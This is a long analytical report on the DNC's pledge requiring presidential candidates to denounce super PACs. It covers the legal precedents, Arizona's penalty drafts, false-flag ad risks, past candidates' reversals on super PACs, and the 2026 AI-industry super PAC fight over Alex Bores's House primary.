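The party also has First Amendment rights. In *Eu v. San Francisco County Democratic Central Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred parties' governing bodies from endorsing candidates in primaries. Later decisions confirmed that a party may generally choose the process it thinks will produce the best nominee. The First Amendment therefore protects both a party's right to prefer candidates who reject outside money and an outside group's right to spend that money. Lawrence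 Lessig, the Harvard law professor behind Maine's super PAC case, gave Arizona's Democrats similar advice, though he also supported their policy.

On this basis, Sandler and Prasad conclude that a state party may make its endorsement conditional on the pledge and censure a candidate who breaks it. It may also withhold its voter file. Any candidate can get the basic list of registered voters from the state, but the party has added years of voters' answers to canvassers and estimates of how each person is likely to vote. The party owns these additions and can set conditions for sharing them.

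For debates, they rely on *Johnson v. Commission on Presidential Debates* (2016). Third-party candidates had sued the commission, a private organisation that the two main parties created, for keeping them out of its general-election debates. The federal district court in Washington dismissed their First Amendment claim because the amendment "binds only the actions of the Government", and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2017. The district court also quoted an earlier ruling that the First Amendment protects a private host's right to organise a debate and choose its content.

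A party that controls access to the ballot is exercising the state's power and must obey the Constitution. In some states, party officials decide who appears on the primary ballot, or a party convention chooses a nominee who automatically goes on the general-election ballot. The principle goes back to *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Texas Democratic Party could not exclude Black voters from its primary by claiming to be a private club. A state party that kept a candidate off the ballot for rejecting the pledge would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge if the candidate had no other way to get on it.

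### How much of the argument applies to the DNC

Sandler and Prasad's memorandum is a legal opinion about state parties, and no court has tested it. None of the cases it cites concerns a party that penalised a candidate for someone else's ads. But most of its reasoning applies to the DNC at least as well as to a state party.

Like the Arizona party, the DNC is a private association, and one of the Arizona party's precedents involved the national party. In *Democratic Party v. Wisconsin* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not make the party seat convention delegates chosen in violation of its rules. The argument about debates also applies to the DNC, since *Johnson* concerned a national body and presidential candidates. The DNC pledge also doesn't affect ballot access, because a candidate who refuses to sign is excluded only from the debates. If the DNC told a state party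 to keep that candidate off a primary ballot, the argument about debates would no longer protect it.

A debate does not choose anyone, and a candidate who misses it can still win votes. An excluded candidate could argue that the debates matter so much that they are really part of the election, and the best precedent for this is *Terry v. Adams* (1953). In that case, a private club in a Texas county held its own whites-only vote before the Democratic primary, and the club's winner almost always went on to win the primary and the office. The Supreme Court held that the arrangement violated the Constitution. Unlike a party that limits who can debate, however, the club had effectively taken over the election and had excluded voters because of their race.

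FEC rules on debates add a modest constraint, which Sandler and Prasad do not discuss. A corporation may not give money to a federal candidate, so a television network that paid for a debate could be making an illegal contribution to every candidate who took part. The FEC exempts debates if the host includes at least two candidates, does not structure the debate to favour one of them, and selects participants by "pre-established objective criteria". The host of a primary debate may limit it to one party's candidates.

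The DNC's requirement should generally pass this test. Everyone can know it in advance, and whether a candidate has signed the pledge and returned a form by the deadline is a matter of fact. Harder cases would arise when the DNC had to decide whether an ad promoted a candidate. If it ruled against a senator over an ad praising the senator's record on drug prices, and the senator refused to denounce the group, the senator could argue that the network had relied on the DNC's opinion instead of an objective criterion. The DNC could reduce that risk by publishing detailed definitions along with the deadlines it has promised. Even a strong complaint to the FEC would probably take far too long to get anyone into the next debate.

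### What a party can do to an outside group

None of these legal arguments gives a party authority over the people who buy the ads. Chris Baker, a Republican consultant in Arizona, told the Arizona Daily Star that the plan put candidates in a bind by holding them responsible for groups they could not legally coordinate with. Newkirk answered that candidates can tell who is helping them and call on those groups to stop. A federal candidate can make that request publicly without breaking the coordination rules, but the group can ignore it. Under the September draft, the candidate would still have had to pay if the group did so.

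The drafters also tried to put some pressure on the groups. Their proposal would have barred consultants and firms that worked on large-donor outside spending from state party contracts for at least six years. It would have barred the groups from working with the state party for the same period, even in general elections. The ban also covered groups that broke the DNC's rules in a presidential primary, so a state party could in theory use a similar clause to strengthen the national pledge. But the DNC would first need a rule that applies to groups, since its pledge imposes duties only on candidates.

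Penalties like these are refusals to do business, which any private organisation can threaten. They could work well against a Democratic advertising firm that depends on party contracts, or a progressive group that canvasses with the party every autumn. But they would have little effect on a cryptocurrency company, which can hire other consultants and does not need the party's help.

### A false-flag ad under each rule

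A group that wants to hurt a candidate could also exploit a financial penalty by buying a false-flag ad, which appears to help the candidate but is meant to trigger the penalty.

In a hypothetical Democratic House primary between Candidates K and L, K's campaign has $2.5 million. A group of rich donors who want L to win sets up a super PAC with a friendly name and spends $2 million on ads that appear to support K. Under the September draft, K would have to give $2 million to charity, the equivalent of 572 donations at the current federal maximum, and would have $500,000 left for the rest of the race.

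The damage also depends on how useful the ads are to K. If a group again has to pay twice as much as a candidate for airtime, $2 million of well-made ads from a sincere supporter is worth $1 million of K's own money. A hostile group could make its ads worthless to K, for example by showing them mainly to people who never vote in primaries. The table shows K's net gain or loss in both cases, assuming each rule applied to this race.

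| Rule | K pays | Result if a sincere supporter buys the ads | Result if a hostile group buys the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona draft, September 2025 | $2 million | K loses $1 million | K loses $2 million |
| Arizona pilot, January 2026 | $1 million | K breaks even | K loses $1 million |
| DNC pledge | Nothing | K gains $1 million | K breaks even |

The example suggests that false-flag ads are more likely than the drafters thought. They expected such ads to carry "large risk and low returns". But if the group spent its $2 million attacking K openly, it would pay the same high rates for airtime, and L would owe $2 million for the help. Pretending to support K does more damage and costs L nothing. Some groups already buy misleading "friendly" ads when there is no penalty to trigger, as Building America's Future's donations to super PACs in 2024 showed.

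Republican groups could exploit Arizona's rule, like the Massachusetts formula, by attacking K so that L has to pay. The January plan reduced this danger by leaving out swing districts, where Republicans have the most to gain.

The DNC pledge is much safer for K, who only has to complete the standard statement denouncing the super PAC. A persistent opponent could set up twenty groups and make K denounce each one, but this would only be a nuisance, and the DNC will notify K's campaign of each statement it has to complete. The false-flag ads could keep K out of a debate only if the campaign missed a deadline or K refused to sign.

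### Whether Arizona's safeguard would work

Under the September draft, the trustees would evaluate false-flag claims. According to the explanatory notes, they could waive the penalty if they thought a group's real aim was to trigger it. K might therefore avoid the $2 million payment, but the draft set no standard of proof, and the trustees could not force anyone to hand over documents or testify.

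A case would be easy if the super PAC had already disclosed a donor who was also L's finance chair. A careful group would route its money through a 501(c)(4) to hide its donors' names, and would make ads that looked sincere. The trustees would have had at most eleven days to investigate and issue a finding, even in a complicated case. Donor reports can easily arrive later than that, and most Arizonans vote early.

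The trustees could also wrongly waive the penalty when the ads were sincere. Any candidate facing a $2 million bill has a reason to claim that the ads were a trick. A supportive super PAC could make that claim more believable by making its ads slightly odd, or by hiring a consultant who had once worked for the other side. If the trustees waived the penalty too readily, supporters would learn how to avoid it, but if waivers were rare, hostile groups would learn to run ads that triggered it against candidates they opposed. The trustees would be party activists, some with friends in the race, so the losing side would often suspect them of favouritism. The party's executive board could overturn their decisions, but it would face the same suspicion.

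### The trade-off in setting a penalty

Lowering the penalty does not solve the problem. To deter sincere supporters, the penalty must at least cancel the value of their ads to the candidate. But unless someone can reliably tell supporters from opponents, a hostile group can always hurt the candidate by buying ads worth less than the penalty.

A party could limit the damage by capping what a campaign owes. Suppose K had to pay 50 percent of the cost of the ads, but never more than a fifth of the campaign's $2.5 million. A hostile group could then take at most $500,000, which would hurt the campaign but not end it. But K would reach the cap after $1 million of ads, and a sincere super PAC could spend more than that without adding to what K owed. A cap would therefore work best against modest spending in a House or local race. In a presidential primary, where one super PAC may spend tens of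 millions of dollars, a cap low enough to protect an innocent candidate would do little to deter a rich supporter.

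## Presidential candidates who rejected super PACs and were helped by them

The DNC pledge calls for a statement from candidates, not money, so hostile groups gain little from false-flag ads, but little deters friendly groups from advertising either. Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elizabeth Warren spoke out against super PACs before any party rule required it. Each stopped objecting when their campaign ran short of money or expected to be outspent.

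### Obama and Priorities USA Action, 2012

Obama had warned that unlimited spending would let lobbyists threaten members of Congress with "an onslaught of negative ads", as BTPM (2012), a public broadcaster in western New York, recalled. In February 2011, two of his White House aides, Bill Burton and Sean Sweeney, left to start Priorities USA, which would use unlimited donations to defend him, according to ABC News' *Changing Positions, Obama Campaign Will Push Support for Democratic Super PAC* (2012). Its super PAC was called Priorities USA Action. In July, Obama's campaign spokesman promised that neither the president nor his campaign staff or aides would raise money for super PACs. The promise covered only the campaign's conduct, so Burton and Sweeney could continue their work.

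The campaign reversed its position on 6 February 2012. Jim Messina, the campaign manager, announced that senior campaign officials and some White House and Cabinet officials would speak at Priorities USA fundraising events, according to PolitiFact's *Obama campaign says officials will now appear at super PAC fundraisers*. The officials would not ask for contributions, and the Obamas would not attend. Roll Call's *Obama backs super PAC* (2012) reported that Messina pointed out that a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney, who became the Republican nominee, had raised $30 million in 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, defending 'super PAC' shift, points to impact on GOP race* reported that Obama still said he would prefer "to completely eliminate that super PAC process".

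The message to donors was clear, even if no official named a sum. In March, Obama's adviser David Plouffe spoke to about two dozen major Democratic donors at the Yale Club in Manhattan. Romney's campaign included a news report of the meeting in a list of Obama's dealings with the group. The American Presidency Project has archived that list.

Priorities USA Action raised about $59,000 in January 2012 and about $2 million in February. Farrant (2012), in *Obama Campaign To Support Obama Super PACs*, described the group as "struggling" before the campaign supported it. The increase suggests that some donors had been waiting for the campaign's approval, but half of February's money came from the comedian Bill Maher. The group's best fundraising months came later in the year, when Democrats knew they would face Romney and had another reason to give.

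By the end of the election, Priorities USA Action had reported about $65 million in independent expenditures, nearly all of it opposing Romney. Romney's main super PAC spent more than twice as much. Obama's earlier promise probably slowed the group's fundraising but did not stop its work. The DNC pledge exempts ads that only attack Republicans, so it would not have applied to the group's attacks on Romney.

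### Biden and Unite the Country, 2019

Biden went further than Obama by explicitly denouncing super PAC support for his 2020 campaign. Pulse Uganda's *Biden Campaign Drops Opposition to Super PAC Support* reports that he also said he would not have approved of such a group if he had run in 2016. But at the start of October 2019 he had only $9 million, far less than his leading rivals.

On 24 October Joe Biden's spokeswoman, Kate Bedingfield, said it was unsurprising that people dedicated to defeating Donald Trump were "organizing in every way permitted by current law". *Fundraising slow, Biden softens opposition to super PAC money* (Hunnicutt and Bernstein, 2019) called this an oblique reference to campaign finance rules. Activists immediately criticised the statement, and Biden's supporters also understood it.

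Four days later, Larry Rasky, a senior aide in two of Biden's earlier presidential campaigns, registered a super PAC called Unite the Country, according to Reuters' *Biden backing super PAC launched after campaign drops opposition* (2019). Mark Doyle, who had worked on the 2008 campaign, chaired the board, and Steve Schale, who had run campaigns in Florida for the Obama–Biden ticket, became a strategist. People rarely put together such a group in four days, so the organizers had probably begun planning while Biden was still officially opposed.

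Unite the Country raised about $3.7 million by the end of the year, roughly two-fifths of what Biden's campaign had on hand at the start of October. It advertised heavily in Iowa, where he finished fourth. He recovered by winning South Carolina at the end of February, and the group supported him in the general election.

The people who ran the group waited for Bedingfield's statement, so it clearly mattered to them. The group's effect on Biden's candidacy is harder to judge. Its ads kept him on the air in Iowa when his own campaign was short of money, but he lost there, and many things changed between Iowa and South Carolina.

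A candidate could make the same statement in 2028 without breaking the DNC pledge. Bedingfield spoke before Unite the Country had bought any ads, and the pledge requires candidates to denounce a group only after a rival reports one of its ads and the DNC upholds the complaint. A candidate could encourage a group in October, let it recruit donors and staff, and denounce it in December.

### Warren and Persist PAC, 2020

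Warren made opposition to super PACs central to her campaign. At a New Hampshire debate on 7 February 2020, she said that everyone on stage except her and Senator Amy Klobuchar was a billionaire or had help from groups with unlimited money. She told the others to "put your money where your mouth is", according to Axios' *Sign of the times* (2020). Good Morning America reported that her website said she "would disavow any Super PAC".

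A week after the debate, a super PAC supporting Klobuchar registered with the FEC. On 18 February, a group of progressive women registered Persist PAC to support Warren, who had finished third in Iowa and fourth in New Hampshire. Its first television ad ran in Nevada days before the state's caucuses, part of an ad purchase of about $1 million, according to The Washington Times (2020). The ad praised her for her work setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and for taking on Wall Street.

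On 20 February, reporters asked Warren to disavow the group, and she declined. She said that she had asked every Democratic candidate to reject super PACs and "couldn't get a single Democrat to go along with me", according to The Hill's *Warren declines to disavow super PAC that supports her*. She was still willing to lead the effort if everyone agreed, but not to give up the help alone. Her campaign told Axios that her position had not changed. She did still want a general ban, but her website had promised to disavow any super PAC and had not made that promise conditional on other candidates doing the same.

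Persist then announced more than $12 million of ad buys, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research organisation. Its markets included San Francisco, Houston and Boston, all in states that voted on Super Tuesday, 3 March. Warren's own campaign had spent only about $1 million on ads in the Super Tuesday states and had begun February with about $2.3 million, according to Vice News' *Elizabeth Warren is having an awkward fight with her own super PAC*. Persist was the main source of Warren's advertising in those states.

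Warren won none of the states that voted on Super Tuesday, including Massachusetts, and left the race on 5 March. On 20 March, Persist, the super PAC supporting her, disclosed who had paid for its ads. It had raised about $15.1 million in February, and $14.6 million of that came from Karla Jurvetson, a wealthy California doctor, according to The Hill's *Federal election filings reveal chief backer of pro-Warren super PAC*. The Intercept's *Silicon Valley Megadonor Karla Jurvetson Fueled Elizabeth Warren's Super PAC* (2020) put Jurvetson's share at 96 percent. An individual could give a candidate up to $2,800 per election that year, so matching Jurvetson's contribution would have taken 5,214 people each giving Warren the maximum. The disclosure rules allowed Persist to wait until after Warren had dropped out to name Jurvetson.

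If the DNC pledge had applied in 2020, it might not have produced a denunciation in time. A complaint filed after the Nevada ad began could easily have missed the deadline for the next debate, on 25 February. The following debate was on 15 March, after Warren had left the race. A group that forms late and spends all its money in two weeks can finish before the DNC requires the candidate it supports to do anything.

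The pledge addresses Warren's argument, because every candidate who wants to debate must denounce the groups covered by an upheld complaint. But she wanted a primary with no super PACs, and the pledge would still allow Jurvetson to spend $14.6 million.

### Giving a super PAC guidance in public

A campaign that has denounced a super PAC can still help it by redboxing, which means posting its preferred messages on a public web page. The FEC allows this. In 2022 Shane Goldmacher of *The New York Times* explained some of the code that campaigns use. When a campaign writes that voters need to "see" a message, it wants television ads, while "read" means mail, "hear" means radio, and "on the go" means digital ads. Some pages also specify which voters to reach, by age, race, sex or city.

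Redboxing is common. *Coordination in Plain Sight* (2023), by Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Saurav Ghosh, identified more than 200 congressional candidates who used it in the 2022 elections. Ghosh worked for the Campaign Legal Center, which wants the FEC to restrict redboxing, but the campaigns had published the pages, so anyone could check them.

A social media post can show outside groups which ads would help a campaign. In February 2020 a senior strategist for Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign wrote on Twitter that Buttigieg's military experience was a good message for Nevada and that it was critical for people there to see it on the air until the caucuses. VoteVets, a veterans' group that had endorsed Buttigieg, soon ran ads in Nevada about his military service. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC, which did not penalise the campaign.

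Campaigns also publish footage that outside groups can use in ads. A candidate may post several minutes of silent video, such as conversations with factory workers or dinner with the family, that has little other obvious use. A group that copies much of it may be making an illegal contribution, but FEC commissioners have disagreed about short clips. Groups can also use public speeches, as in the video that launched Unite the Country, which included parts of Biden's standard campaign speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pro-Biden super PAC makes debut*.

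Former aides need less guidance because they already know the candidate. Rasky had worked on Biden's campaigns in 1988 and 2008, so the FEC's 120-day rule for former employees was no obstacle. He did not need inside information to know how Biden liked to present himself or which donors might contribute.

Candidate A from the earlier example could combine a denunciation with a redbox. The campaign writes on its website that voters in Nevada "need to see" how Candidate A lowered hospital bills as governor, and a super PAC turns this into a television ad. A rival reports the ad, and Candidate A completes the DNC's statement denouncing the group but leaves the web page up. Two weeks later, the campaign replaces "Nevada" with "South Carolina" and adds a paragraph about Candidate B's votes in Congress. The super PAC moves its ads to South Carolina and starts attacking Candidate B. Candidate A owes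 no further statement because the candidate has already denounced the group once.

The terms on the DNC's website do not mention or forbid redboxing, published footage or groups run by former aides. George Hornedo, a lawyer who has worked on election law, summarizes the pledge's duties in *When the Rules Meet Reality* (2026) and does not mention these practices either.

The pledge bans asking state and local parties for ads. The DNC could have written a rule against redboxing by extending that ban to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s and defining a request to include public instructions. Philadelphia's ethics board adopted a rule against redboxing in city elections before the 2023 mayoral race. Such a rule would be easier for the DNC to enforce than most, because the instructions have to be public for the super PAC to use them, and rival campaigns would be looking for them.

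Without such a rule, a campaign that redboxes for a group it has denounced risks little more than ridicule. The risk of ridicule may deter an obvious red box on the campaign's home page, but it is less likely to deter a strategist's post about what Nevadans should see on television, since most voters would not recognise the post as an instruction to the group.

### What voters make of sponsors and denunciations

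Denouncing an ad might still make it less effective, if voters then trusted it less or held it against the candidate it helped. Experiments on ad sponsors give some reason to doubt that voters would react this way.

Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov, in *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* (2012), showed a national sample of American adults an attack ad and varied its apparent sponsor. When the sponsor was the opposing candidate, the ad hurt its target but also made viewers think less of the sponsor. This backlash was much smaller when the sponsor was an unknown independent group, which made the attack more effective overall.

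Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found a similar pattern in *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015). In three experiments, they showed people identical negative ads with different sponsors. Candidates gained when a party or an outside group made the attack for them, and gained most when it was an outside group. The most likely reason was that many people did not connect the ad with the candidate it helped.

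If viewers rarely connect an attack ad with the candidate it helps, that candidate has little blame to escape by denouncing it. The denunciation might even create the connection by telling voters which candidate the group was helping. Or it might persuade them that the candidate had nothing to do with the ad, so that the candidate benefits from the attack and also gains a reputation for fair play. The second outcome seems more likely when voters hear about the denunciation but not about the candidate's ties to the group.

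Information about donors appears to help the target of an attack. In an earlier experiment, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky found that participants who were told who had funded a group's attack ad supported the attacked candidate more than those who saw the ad without that information. The effect also seemed to depend on how the researchers presented the information. This supports disclosure more than denunciation, because the DNC's statement need not tell voters who gave the money. In Warren's case, only Jurvetson and the group itself could have told voters that before Super Tuesday.

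These findings concern attack ads, whereas Persist's first ad praised Warren. They also come from experiments in which people answered questions soon after watching an ad, so they give little evidence of what voters remember weeks later. A much larger project suggests that the sponsor may matter less than the smaller experiments imply. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, reports 59 experiments that tested 49 real ads from candidates and outside groups on about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, one ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and changed vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effects did not vary much with who had paid for the ad.

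The results do not directly contradict each other, because Coppock and his colleagues compared different real ads, while Brooks and Murov changed the sponsor of the same ad. But if a well-made ad has such a small effect on viewers, a short standard statement on a party website will probably have a smaller one, especially since most voters will never read it.

No published experiment appears to have tested how voters respond when a candidate disavows a super PAC. A useful experiment would show all participants the same super PAC ad, then tell some that the candidate had denounced the group and others that the candidate had done so because the party required it. If the denunciation had less effect on the second group, the DNC would know that requiring it had weakened it. Until someone runs such an experiment, claims about how voters will react to the denunciations are guesses, including the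 claim that candidates may gain from them.

### Whether a candidate's rejection deters donors and staff

There is better evidence that a candidate's rejection of outside groups affects the people who fund and run them. The clearest case is from the spring of 2008, when Obama's fundraisers told donors not to give to independent groups. Progressive Media USA, which had planned to raise $40 million to campaign against the Republican nominee, John McCain, sharply scaled back its work in deference to Obama. He was already raising record sums, so donors could see that he meant it and could afford to go without the groups' help.

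The later episodes fit the same explanation. Priorities USA Action raised little until Obama's campaign endorsed it, and Biden's former aides registered their super PAC only after he had dropped his objection. In both cases the candidate's opposition seems to have delayed the spending by months. Such a delay could matter in a primary, where a candidate who runs short of money in October may be out of the race by February.

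In both cases, the campaigns changed their positions because they were worried about money, and the same worry would have encouraged supporters to give even without the reversals. Nobody can say how much of the new money the reversals produced, because we don't know what donors would have done if Obama and Biden had kept objecting.

Persist shows that some people will start a super PAC without the candidate's approval. Its founders registered it while Warren's website still promised to disavow any super PAC. They may have guessed that a candidate with so little money would not refuse the help, and two days later she confirmed that she would not. Jurvetson may have given money because of Warren's answer, or she may have planned to give it anyway. If Warren had firmly disavowed the group on 20 February, the case would have been a much better test of whether a candidate can stop one.

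In 2016, Bernie Sanders campaigned against super PACs and said he did not want one, but a super PAC funded by National Nurses United, a union, spent more than $1 million supporting him. The nurses wanted his health policies and had little reason to think he would resent their help. Candidates have the most influence over donors who want a relationship with the next president, and much less over a union or an ideological donor who mainly wants a particular person to win.

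The DNC's rule will probably discourage donors less than Obama's message did in 2008, because donors could tell that he had chosen to send it. His fundraisers also contacted donors privately, while the pledge requires only a public statement. A candidate who really wants the money to stop can still have fundraisers contact donors privately, and donors will notice which candidates do.

The pressure to accept help will also differ between candidates. Members of Congress can transfer money from their federal campaigns to a presidential race, but governors cannot transfer state campaign funds. Senator Mark Kelly had more than $26 million at the end of September 2026, and Senator Cory Booker had about $23 million in mid-November, according to *Politico* figures that Hornedo cites. A governor who starts with nothing is more likely to end up in Biden's position of October 2019. Transferred money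 may also run out, since Warren brought about $10.4 million into her presidential campaign and still needed help a year later.

Greenwood reported that when the DNC announced the pledge, Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, warned that it would favor candidates who can pay for their own campaigns and that the nominee might have to take back a denunciation when the general election began. Republicans responded to Obama's reversal with a web video about a "failed promise", but he and Biden both won their elections. A 2028 nominee who reverses can at least say that the party required the original statement, and donors may have expected that excuse since the primary.

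## AI industry super PACs in the 2026 primaries

Former aides set up Priorities USA Action and Unite the Country, each to elect one candidate, so that candidate's disapproval could at least delay the group. An issue-driven group chooses candidates by their position on a policy. It needs nobody's approval, and it can spend heavily to defeat someone without backing anyone in the race. In 2026, two well-funded networks of this kind fought over how government should regulate artificial intelligence.

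Both followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake collected a huge sum, punished candidates who opposed the rules its companies wanted, and supported allies or potential allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that much of the group's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of being targeted next. Fairshake also spends small amounts on candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards friends and makes the group look hard to beat.

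### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks, was founded in August 2025 by Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, strategists from opposite parties. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly politicians of both parties in state and national races and oppose policies that "stifle innovation". Its main aim is a single, light set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

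The lead super PAC raises most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. A third affiliate, Building the Future, started running ads for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026. The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that draws on FEC filings, shows that the super PACs raised $80.8 million and made $37.6 million in independent expenditures in 50 races. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Together, the four gave about 93 percent of the total raised.

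Leading the Future claimed a larger total in April, announcing that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure may include pledges and money for the nonprofit, neither of which would appear in the super PACs' filings.

The network ended the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Some of its spending outside federal independent expenditures went to state politics, including a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, as WYSU (2026) reported in June. Sledge also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings,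 *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### Public First and other groups

Public First, the main network opposing Leading the Future, supports stronger AI safeguards and opposes federal attempts to block state laws without adequate national rules to replace them. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started it a few months after Leading the Future launched. It also has an affiliate for each party, with Jobs and Democracy PAC backing Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC backing Republicans. Much of the network's money comes through its 501(c)(4), Public First Action.

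Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is the nonprofit's best-known donor. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift in February, citing the risks of misuse and of AI systems acting outside their users' control. It gave another $20 million in July. The company described the gifts as a way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", according to Axios (2026).

Anthropic said when it made the second gift that Public First Action could not use either one to influence any candidate's election. A restricted gift can still help an election campaign indirectly by paying for policy work that other donors would otherwise have to fund. Public First Action had also raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so at least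 $60 million had come from elsewhere.

The public cannot see who gave most of that $60 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). This was dark money, meaning that the original donors were not disclosed. Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed more about who paid for their ads, but that network's own nonprofit discloses as little about its donors as Public First Action does.

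Public First's bipartisan super PAC names its donors, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, so some OpenAI employees were funding opposition to a network that their company's president had helped fund.

Anthropic also has a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which may give limited sums directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the PAC's money comes from voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year. The DNC pledge would not apply to a committee like this, because it stays within the federal contribution limits.

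Meta concentrated on state elections. In 2025 it created a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates of either party who favour light regulation of AI. It created a separate committee for California the same year. The fight over seats in Congress was mainly between Leading the Future and Public First.

Spending by the two sides was more even than the size of Leading the Future's donations might suggest. By late June, groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and groups favouring a lighter approach had spent $22 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). More than half of that money went to a single House primary in Manhattan.

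### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, was one of several Democrats running to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future wanted Congress to override such state laws.

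Other Democrats supported AI regulation too, but Bores had led the effort, which made him a useful example. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network was warning politicians what would happen if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input. Bores saw the campaign the same way and complained that it would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, Newsday reported.

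The best-known attack ads were about immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company whose software Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses, and the ads accused him of profiting from the agency's work. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its ICE contract. The accusation suited an audience of Manhattan Democrats, but it was awkward coming from Leading the Future, whose backers included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

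Leading the Future began by spending $118,000 against Bores in 2025, according to LittleSis, and quickly spent more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic affiliate entered the race in February with $450,000 in support of Bores. The March figures below come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and the final ones from Citation Needed and Stan.

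| Date | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| March 2026 | $1.95 million | $602,208 |
| Final total | $8.2 million | About $15 million |

Estimates of the spending in support of Bores vary. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the groups that favoured regulation. By either estimate, outside groups supporting Bores spent much more than Leading the Future spent against him.

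Bores made the attacks part of his campaign and, according to LittleSis, embraced the role of Leading the Future's villain. He later told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

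The timing gives Calvin's explanation some support. A March poll put Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Public First had spent only about $600,000 by then, so the millions it spent later cannot explain his rise to that point. But Public First Action had commissioned the poll, and little-known candidates often gain support once they start campaigning. After March, both sides spent so much that nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from that of $15 million in pro-Bores advertising.

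Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores finished second. Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler had chosen him as a successor, and a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Most observers had expected Lasher to beat Bores.

NOTUS described the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, and the network's only target, Bores, did lose. But the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on new data centres, and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat, it failed. Public First also missed its goal, which Kovacevich described as being able to say it had elected a champion of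 regulation.

### The Bores race under the DNC pledge

The DNC pledge does not cover House races, so no candidate in New York had to denounce anyone. Suppose, though, that the same groups had run the same ads in a presidential primary under the pledge, and that the DNC had upheld complaints about all of them. The DNC's published terms would then have required these statements:

| Group | Ads | Candidates who must denounce the group |
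|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | $8.2 million against Bores | Lasher and every other opponent of Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | About $15 million for Bores | Bores |
| Bloomberg's super PAC | $10 million for Lasher | Lasher |

As in the invented example, denouncing Think Big would not have reduced its spending. Its first $118,000 of ads, in 2025, could have triggered every denunciation, and the group would still have had about $8 million to spend.

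The denunciations would have applied to Think Big but not necessarily to Leading the Future, because the DNC's terms leave unclear whether affiliated committees count as one organisation or several. If they count separately, the network could be denounced again each time it used a new affiliate, but voters would see a series of unfamiliar names with nothing to connect them to the AI industry.

Lasher and Bores's other rivals would each have had to complete a form about Think Big. None of them had asked for its attacks on Bores, and condemning the attacks would not have won back any voters the ads had turned against him. Lasher gave up little by making such a statement on the night he won. He told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them, after he had already received whatever benefit the attacks had brought him.

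The rule would have helped Bores somewhat. He was already campaigning against the AI industry's money, and he could have used an official list to show that every opponent had denounced the group behind the ads. That might have made some voters doubt the accusations about ICE.

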